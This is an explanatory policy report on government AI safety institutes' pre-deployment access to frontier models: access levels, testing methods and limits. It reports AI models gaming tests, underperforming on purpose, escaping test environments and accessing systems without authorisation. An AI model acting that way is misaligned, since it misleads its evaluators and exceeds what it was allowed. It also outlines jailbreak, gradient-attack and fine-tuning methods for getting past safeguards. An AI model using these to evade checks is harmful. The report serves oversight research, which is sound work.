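# Pre-deployment access for government AI safety institutes: what they need, what they have been given, and what is lost without it

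## What is pre-deployment access, and which government bodies seek it?

Pre-deployment access lets an outside tester examine an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Several governments now want it for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A handful of companies build these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two government bodies that have done most of the testing are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. Both need the companies' agreement to get access. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express, October 2026) reports that AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers.

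### The life of a frontier model

To build a model, a developer first trains a neural network on vast amounts of text, code and images. This training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next. Further training enables the model to follow instructions and work as an agent, using tools and carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

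Safety training overlaps with that later phase. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts, and bans users who misuse the model. Together, these protections are called the model's safeguards. Developers can also keep a version without the refusal training, called a helpful-only model, because when a model refuses a request, testers can't see whether it was able to fulfill it.

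The next stage is usually internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model, often before anyone outside has seen it. The company may then choose a limited release to selected organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public and gave it to a group of American companies, as ABC Color reported in *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). General release is the last stage. Most leading American developers sell access to a model that stays on computers they control, so they can still add a filter or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release, because the parameters are published for anyone to download.

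Government testers normally get access to a finished or nearly finished version of a model, between internal deployment and general release, and they continue testing after release. CAISI's agreements cover models "before they are publicly available" and assessment after deployment, according to NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The press release reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were unreleased at the time. AISI also tests before and after deployment, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

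In "pre-deployment access", "deployment" means release outside the company. The developer's engineers may have been using a model for weeks before a government tester gets access to it. Limited release makes the start of deployment harder to define. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and whether that counts as a pre-deployment test depends on whether deployment starts with the first outside customer or with the general public.

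### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, as The New York Times recounted in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It was first called the AI Safety Institute. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, whose mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances.

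On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute was dropping "Safety" from its name. Ten days later, he explained the change in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee (Kyle, 2025). The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team in partnership with the Home Office, and was told to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they come from.

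How much changed in practice is debatable. In that day's press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". That seems about right for the testing of dangerous abilities. Kyle's letter allowed that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and in late 2026 AISI's list of research areas still included alignment (whether a model reliably behaves as its makers intend), control of models that don't, and AI's influence on people's views. The renaming removed some social questions from the institute's scope and added crime, but otherwise mostly changed how ministers described the work.

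The AI Security Institute is large and technical by government standards. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority use of a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times reported £360 million in government backing without saying over what period. This is presumably a multi-year total, since it is more than five times the annual figure. In October 2026 the finance ministry promised a further £120 million, also without giving a period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. Those below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000, and The New York Times found that many had given up multimillion-dollar packages to join.

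Accounts from 2026 differ on which department AISI belongs to because it moved from DSIT that summer. On 22 July, the government announced that it would split up DSIT's functions and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The government's main website now lists AISI under the Cabinet Office, but AISI's own website still listed it under DSIT in November.

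### CAISI

The American body also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a break with regulation, but the body's main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

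By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which officials shorten to CAISSI. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That order probably led to the new name.

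The US centre's remit is wider than AISI's in one respect and narrower in another. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official description, makes it the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre will make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It will also assess foreign models for hidden flaws, track rival countries' progress, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, whereas AISI has no comparable brief to defend an industry.

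CAISI is much smaller than AISI. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives a figure of about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year government loan. AISI has almost six times that amount and more than three times the staff.

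The centre's leadership has also been unstable this year. In April the White House removed a new director after four days. The successor left within months, and in November the head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's news listing does include an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Testers don't need permission to assess a model like that once it is released, but by then the public has it too.

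### The EU AI Office and the international network

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. This role gives it legal powers to demand information and evaluate models, while AISI and CAISI have only agreements.

Other countries have set up institutes closer to the British pattern, including Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, according to the New York Times. Many of these institutes meet in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the US government first convened in San Francisco in November 2024. AISI has coordinated the network since December 2025. Baroness Lloyd, a British technology minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that it had ten members, including Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, the US and the EU. Parallel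 Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces her speech.

The network has published key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems, and AISI shares its best practice with other members. Agreements between pairs of institutes provide for closer cooperation. The one Britain and Australia signed in May 2026 covers research findings, information on what frontier models can do, and possible staff exchanges, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. AISI and CAISI have gone further and jointly tested unreleased models. But membership of the network doesn't entitle an institute to access any company's model, so each must still get its own access or rely on what a partner may pass on.

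### What AISI and CAISI cannot do

After testing a model, AISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to fix and when to launch. Unlike a drug regulator, AISI does not approve or certify products and cannot block a release. It shares its evidence on the most serious risks with other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Baroness Lloyd said that AISI had tested more than 30 models under this arrangement and that the government thought it the best way to proceed.

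CAISI is in the same position. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The US government can still stop a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable, but Transformer reported that CAISI, which is part of the department, had only a peripheral role in the decision.

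The agreements also do not give access to everything inside a company. AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to developers' approaches, while The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both may be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Access ranges from black-box (the model's outputs only) through grey-box (some internal signals, or the ability to train the model further) to white-box (its full internal workings).

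Private testers run some of the same tests as government institutes. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research studies deception by models. These testers depend just as much on companies' consent. The Associated Press noted that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Private testers also lack the government's classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and direct contact with the ministers who would have to act on worrying results.

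### What the testers measure

Some tests measure what a model can do. In one AISI exercise, testers see how far a model gets through a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. A model may fail such a test because nobody asked it in the right way. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. Poor elicitation can produce a false negative, in which a test misses a dangerous ability. A helpful-only model removes one source of such errors, which is why developers, according to NIST, frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

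To measure how well the safeguards hold, testers need a different version of the model, the one customers would use, with all its protections in place. They then try to get past those protections as determined attackers would. The New York Times watched four AISI staff ask a chatbot for dangerous information. When it declined, they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. A model's safeguards can be strong or weak whether or not it has dangerous capabilities, so this measurement is independent of the capability measurement.

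The remaining question is how a model tends to behave when it acts alone, with no attacker involved. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that when an agent is asked to book a flight, a tester who checks only the final booking may see a success and miss a huge mistake the agent made on the way. So testers need a record of every step. They would also like the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which companies often hide from users. Even a full record can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. AISI studies this possibility as a separate research subject.

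## Why would a government test a model before release rather than after?

A government could avoid most of the negotiation over access by waiting until a model is on sale, when any tester can open an account and start work, though only with the safeguards switched on. There are five main arguments for testing earlier. They rest on different premises, and some of them support testing from release day nearly as well.

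### Fixing flaws while the launch can still change

The most practical reason is that the developer can fix the weaknesses testers find before customers get the model. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, described AISI's work as finding and fixing vulnerabilities in models "before they are widely used". A developer that learns of a weakness early can also delay the launch, leave out a feature or sell to a small group first.

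Testing before release is worthwhile only if outside testers find problems that the developer missed or left alone, fixing those problems before release is worth more than fixing them afterwards, and the developer acts on the findings. Testers do find problems. The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The advantage of fixing them before release is less clear. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter a week after launch, so early testing mainly removes the period in which customers have the model and the flaw is not yet fixed. If testing and repair take three weeks, starting on release day leaves the public exposed for those three weeks. That matters a lot if an amateur could break the safeguards in an afternoon, and much less if it would take a specialist team months.

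Launch plans can change late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to customers. The company said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards. Because OpenAI was acting on its own judgement, this is weak evidence about what a company would do if a government tester were worried and the company weren't.

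*Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, argues that evaluations are meaningless unless someone has the power to block a dangerous model. It compares the voluntary system to one in which a drug company sets the standards for its own trials and the regulator cannot refuse approval.

Companies do repair what AISI reports to them, the head of its red team (the staff who simulate attacks) told The New York Times, so calling the tests "meaningless" goes too far. Such repairs usually cost little, and they protect the company's reputation as well as the public. The critics have a stronger case when the repairs are expensive, as when the institute thinks a model needs another three months of work and the company disagrees. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that voluntary cooperation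 does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. Even then the test may matter, because a worrying result could lead other parts of government to use their own powers, such as US export controls.

### Releases that nobody can undo

The case for testing an open-weight model before release holds only if nobody can recall the copies, users can remove the developer's protections, and the model is dangerous enough for that to matter.

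MPs heard evidence that some models cannot be reliably recalled once they have been widely copied, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied one of the more promising protections, which is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Its October 2026 work on open-weight protein models, listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, found that this filtering was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning, so someone with the right data may be able to train the missing ability back in.

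The timing of a test matters most for open-weight models, because a government that tests one on release day can only learn what it now faces. But the developers to whom this argument most applies are probably the ones whose models British and American testers have the least chance of seeing early. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly produce open-weight models and are outside the UK's jurisdiction.

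A test before release may also miss abilities that emerge later, because people can find better ways to use a model even if its parameters stay the same. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says that users can improve a model in ways that testers cannot foresee. Similarly, the institute's later work shows that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes the ability that testers measure.

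For a model hosted on the developer's own computers, AISI's approach is to test again whenever something important changes. The developer might add web search or a longer context window, or an outsider might publish new agent software or a new way around safeguards. Testing after release is therefore necessary however good the earlier test was. For an open-weight model, a repeat test can reveal a new danger, but the developer can't recall the weights that people have already downloaded. Testers would have to try fine-tuning the model and giving it tools before release, then leave a safety margin for methods that don't exist yet. There is no settled way to decide how big that margin should be.

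### Warning time

Testing a model before release gives a government time to prepare, which serves AISI's founding aim of minimising surprise. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments learned of new frontier models only when the company announced them or chose to tell officials beforehand. If a government knows that a model can find and exploit software flaws, it can warn the operators of hospitals and power grids before attackers get hold of the model. Ministers can also decide what to do without a crisis under way.

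Early warning helps only if the people who get it can act on it in the time available. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that finding vulnerabilities protects key services only when someone can identify the affected systems and deploy fixes. In October 2026 Narayan said that a government initiative had already fixed more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). This shows that the British state can fix a large number of vulnerabilities, but not how quickly. Three weeks' notice would probably help a well-staffed security team but do little for a hospital with equipment it can't easily update. Preparing for a biological threat would take even longer.

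A government that waits until release to test a model gets almost no warning about that model, since attackers can start using it the same day. But testing a closed model also helps a government learn what open-weight models will soon be able to do. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that tests a closed model on its release day therefore still has roughly four to seven months before anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability. Starting three weeks earlier lengthens that warning by between a tenth and a sixth, a modest gain that becomes proportionally larger as the gap shrinks.

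Testers can get some warning from trends without early access. The AI Security Institute wants tests that give partial credit for incomplete solutions, so that testers can see models getting close to a dangerous ability before any model has it. Results from models already released are good enough for this, though they come somewhat late.

The pace of attacks makes short delays more harmful. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He gave no breakdown, and part of the rise could be due to victims recognising and reporting such attacks more often.

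### A check by someone with nothing to sell

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak told The New York Times. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has reasons to launch it on time and to interpret ambiguous results favorably. Developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers and Law reported that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees also described commercial pressures and contract terms that discourage staff from raising concerns.

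An outside check helps if the tester is independent and can see enough to contradict the company. AISI has no product to sell, but it depends on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to avoid quarrels with them. Governments also have their own interests. Britain wants AI investment, and CAISI has a brief to defend American technology. Government testers are therefore more independent than a company testing its own model, but they aren't fully independent.

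This argument also applies fairly well to testing after release. If a company has overstated how strong its safeguards are, an institute can show that on release day or a month later, and the prospect of exposure should make companies more careful in advance. If the test comes later, however, customers rely on a false claim in the meantime. The tester also doesn't have to be a government, since METR or Apollo Research could do much of this work with the same access.

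### False comfort

An independent check can also do harm if people treat a reassuring result as proof of safety. Such a result can be wrong or irrelevant in several ways.

One risk of testing before release is that the company ships something different from what it submitted. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. It also argued that testing a model on its own reveals little about an app built on it, because safety depends on who uses the app and where.

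The tests may also be too simple. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first and then comply after the user reframes it over a long conversation.

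In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that the science was too young for its evaluations to certify a system as safe, and that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out the abilities a well-motivated attacker might reach. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and noted that testers often face time pressure when a launch is close. Methods have improved since then, but models have also become harder to test. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can lead testers to overestimate a model's abilities rather than underestimate them, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure.

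The two possible results therefore deserve very different weight. If testers get a model to give working instructions for an attack, the danger is real however crude the test was. If they fail, the model may be safe, or they may have run out of time or ideas. The objection that tests give false comfort is a good reason not to let companies or ministers cite a test as a pass, but a poor reason to have no test, since the public would then have only the company's own assurance, which has the same weaknesses. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute took roughly this position in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, saying that evaluations have a role but policymakers should be wary of basing decisions on them.

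Testing before release probably makes the problem somewhat worse. Testers have less time than they would after release, and their result arrives just as the company is writing its launch announcement.

### Knowledge that only governments hold

To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would help a terrorist, a tester needs to know which steps terrorists find hard. Governments know more about this than companies do, and much of what they know is secret. The AI Security Institute said that detailed models of how harm could happen often require highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them.

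This argument assumes that the secret knowledge changes the test or how its results are read, and that a government can't simply give that knowledge to the company. Both assumptions are plausible, but outsiders can't check the first. Using secret knowledge also creates difficulties. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, slow and restrictive security clearance can prevent experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. The people who understand the models best may therefore be unable to work alongside the people who understand the weapons. The government also has to decide what to tell the developer afterwards, and in 2024 AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that touched on national security.

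The ability to run classified tests is a reason for governments to test models, but not by itself a reason to test before release, because the tests would be just as accurate a month after launch. It strengthens the case for early access only in combination with the other arguments. If only a government would recognise a flaw, nobody else will catch it before customers, attackers or downloaders have the model.

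### Is release already too late?

All five arguments assume that the danger starts at release. Safety testing for cars and toys works on the same assumption, since the main risk is to the buyer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the non-profit METR, argues that powerful AI can cause harm before release. A thief could steal a model that exists only on the company's computers, or an employee could misuse it. An AI agent working inside the company could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. A test shortly before the public launch comes too late for all of these risks.

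Developers can use a model internally for weeks before releasing it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues noted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Apollo Research added that companies use their internal models to help build the next ones, which then help build their successors. A model that a government first tests at release may therefore already have helped build a stronger one.

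In early 2025 much of this was prediction, but by the autumn of 2026 there were documented cases. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had got out of test environments. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in AISI's own testing. AISI had given agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people.

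On 12 October 2026 Narayan told AI companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The same day, his own experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI said it would set out the technical practices and controls that developers most urgently needed and work with them on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but that it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

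That post is a notable shift for an institute known mainly for testing models around their release. In it, AISI accepted most of METR's diagnosis and offered expertise but did not demand earlier access, roughly as one would expect from a body that works by consent. The American agencies took a similar line four days later. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reported that NIST, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including a risk assessment before each training run.

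Others reply that access should start earlier if the risk does. METR proposed, as a minimum, that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Belfield would have developers notify the government of a planned training run, before the model exists, and they might eventually need approval for it, as rocket launches do. Since nobody can measure the abilities of an untrained model, regulators would use the amount of computing power as a rough guide to the risk.

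A third proposal puts evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended giving independent evaluators the same kind of access to systems, staff and documents that an employee has. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear route for raising the alarm. They would assess the model's alignment, how the company monitors its internal agents and what it permits those agents to do. An Australian parliamentary committee has since endorsed the idea of embedded evaluators, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Embedding evaluators seems the best fit for the problem, because the risk from internal use depends on the company's own controls, which outsiders can't discover by questioning the model.

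Earlier access has drawbacks. An unfinished model differs from the one customers will get, so early results may not carry over. The AI Security Institute called it an open scientific question how similar two versions must be for results from one to apply to the other. Testing can also be more dangerous at that stage because, as OpenAI acknowledged, developers are less certain of a model's alignment during training and have to rely more on containment.

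Earlier access does not replace the test before release. METR itself conceded that testing before release can prevent many harms from outside users and is probably necessary, though insufficient. Release extends access from a company's staff to anyone with an account or a download link. Testers also can't attack the safeguards that customers will face until the developer has built them, and those safeguards are often among the last things to be ready.

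## What kind of access, and how much time, does a government tester need?

Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. To learn whether the same model could explain it without its refusal training, a tester needs a version that the public never gets. The tester may also have to look inside the network to learn whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. A company can therefore truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model before release, even if the institute could only type prompts for a few days.

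*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a vocabulary for these differences, dividing access into the model itself, information about the model, and time.

### Access to the model, information and time

Model access runs from black-box (outputs only) to white-box (the full internal workings). Access to information covers the training data, the planned product, the company's own test results and the design of the safeguards. Some information is easy to hand over, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). A tester who has it can see whether a poor answer comes from a lack of ability or from an instruction not to answer. For other information, testers get only the company's assurance. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not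 contradict OpenAI's internal results, and METR had to take this on trust.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. A tester with little time learns more from each run if the company reveals the probabilities behind the model's answers. But a tester with three days won't have time to read extensive documentation. Some gaps can't be filled this way. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by questioning the model, even for someone who has the full training data.

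Charnock and colleagues then group the possibilities into three access levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. It includes more than the label suggests: a helpful-only model, the chain of thought, the ability to switch off filters, and copies of the model saved at different points in training.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning (further training) on the tester's own data, the probabilities behind each word, the filters' responses, and a fuller description of the company's own tests.
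- AL3 adds the network's internal states, the filters themselves, full internal test reports, and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the outside result.

The levels are an attempt to define "adequate" in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which AI developers can sign. The code calls for "adequate" access and resources and for "appropriate" measures, but it doesn't mention access levels. Charnock and colleagues matched AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. They relied on published accounts and conversations with experts, and they accept that others could read the code differently.

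According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model by January 2026. Companies had granted parts of AL2. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly provide AL2.

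The levels are useful for quick comparison, but an institute drafting an agreement would do better to list each permission it wants. A company might allow fine-tuning but withhold the chain of thought, a combination that fits none of the levels. The paper is also unclear about time. Its summary of AL1 specifies at least 20 business days, while the surrounding text describes testers at that level as having too little time to repeat a test or design a new one.

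### What each kind of access tells a tester

Plain queries to the finished product show what a customer or an amateur attacker could get out of it, but not what knowledge the model contains.

Using a helpful-only model removes the refusals but usually not the filters, which are separate programs. To test ability, the tester needs both removed. To test safeguards, the tester wants to switch the filters on and off one at a time. Suppose that 1,000 attacks on a product all fail because the filter catches every one, but the model alone would have complied with 900. Anyone who got around the filter would then find that the model usually complied. The tester can't discover this if the product can only be tested with all its safeguards on.

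Even a helpful-only model may not show everything it can do. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) noted in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against refusals may remove only overt refusals, leaving a model that answers every question but answers some badly.

The chain of thought helps to explain why a model failed. An agent that gives up halfway through a simulated cyberattack may have lacked the skill, run into a broken tool, or decided that the task was improper. The final output can look the same in each case, though the implications are very different. However, the reasoning text doesn't reliably show why the model acted as it did. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its report on a model released in 2025, Anthropic wrote that a model's reasoning is often misleading, but not so misleading that it is useless. The company had no good test of how faithful the reasoning was.

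Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. They help testers measure how likely rare answers are. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the interface lets the tester supply that answer and see the log-probabilities of its parts, the tester can add them up to calculate its likelihood directly. This method suits short answers with predictable wording, but helps much less with long agent tasks, which a model could complete in many different ways.

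A tester who can fine-tune a model can check whether someone with a modest amount of data could restore an ability that the developer suppressed. Any user can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a test without fine-tuning leaves out the most obvious attack. Developers of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, and anyone who stole the parameters could also fine-tune the model.

The deepest level of access lets a tester see the model's activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A tester can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns associated with, for example, deception. Gradients show how a small change to the input would alter the output, so a tester can use them to run an automated search for prompts that break the safeguards instead of guessing.

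For each main question, the table lists the minimum access needed to answer it and the level Charnock and colleagues assign to that access.

| Question | Least access needed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Can a customer get dangerous help from the product? | Plain queries, with all safeguards on | AL1 |
| What could the model do if it never refused? | Helpful-only model, with filters off | AL1 |
| Which safeguard stopped an attack? | A separate switch for each filter | AL1 |
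| How close did an attack come to passing a filter? | The filter's responses | AL2 |
| Did an agent lack the skill, or did it decline? | Raw chain of thought | AL1 |
| How likely is one particular rare answer? | Log-probabilities | AL2 |
| Can retraining restore a suppressed ability? | Fine-tuning on the tester's data | AL2 |
| Does the model register a test without mentioning it? | Activations | AL3 |
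| Does it behave worse when it no longer registers a test? | Activations that the tester can alter | AL3 |
| Can an automated search guided by the model's internals break it? | Gradients | AL3 |

### How shallow access misses dangerous abilities

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard argument for giving testers more than query access. It starts from the fact that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They try the prompts that occur to them, so their results depend on their imagination.

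According to Casper and colleagues, internal access makes the search for flaws more efficient and turns up different flaws. People tend to write attacks in ordinary language, while gradient methods find strings of apparent gibberish that no person would think to try. Keeping a model closed doesn't fully protect it from such attacks. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient methods on open models and using the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

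Internal access can also give evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from queries alone. Casper and colleagues used the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A tester could find no sign of this in thousands of conversations and still be unable to rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had seemed conservative or liberal, the tester would have better evidence that the model doesn't flatter users in this way.

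They also wanted what they called outside-the-box access, meaning documents, code, data and internal test results. Charnock and colleagues later called roughly the same thing model information. The earlier paper classifies fine-tuning as white-box access and the later one classifies it as grey-box, so an agreement that promises "grey-box access" leaves open whether the tester may fine-tune.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, and argues that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and lets testers observe how the system really behaves. This position conflicts less than it seems to with the case for deeper access, which concerns what a rigorous test needs beyond that minimum. Observing real behaviour is useful because an odd pattern in the activations may never lead to any harmful output. But queries show how the model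 will behave in use only if the tester's prompts resemble those of later users and the model treats both alike.

Casper and colleagues mostly surveyed other people's research. The following year, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make a small open-weight model from Meta "unlearn" biology that could help someone build a weapon. They tested 65 versions of the model, including one from other researchers. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's parameters or activations.

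One of the unlearning methods cut a model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score to 38%, so a tester with only query access would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. Altering the model raised it to 71%. With another method, the best prompt attack recovered two percentage points, while the best attack that altered the model recovered 40.

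The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The AISI researchers also ran a prompt attack that they kept secret from their co-authors, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, which seems too little to teach a model biology from scratch, so the knowledge was most likely already in the models.

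The result is less conclusive for the models that AISI usually tests. Every model in the experiment was derived from a single eight-billion-parameter network, far smaller than a frontier model. The attack also overstates what customers could extract from a closed model that they can't fine-tune, which is why Che and colleagues presented it as a cautious estimate. An institute that can report both numbers can give ministers a range, from what today's prompt attacks achieve to what a future attack or theft of the model might allow.

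In that experiment, the researchers had suppressed the knowledge. A model might also hide an ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest to see whether testers would notice. In the main round, a red team prepared five models from a larger open-weight network and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A blue team of three or four people had to identify those two. The blue team started with 160 person-hours, along with transcripts, prompts and probes.

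The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three models that were not sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. The red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their failures look natural. Probing activations worked better than reading outputs, but the probes gave false alarms on some models because the red team had given them odd habits, such as using double negatives. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

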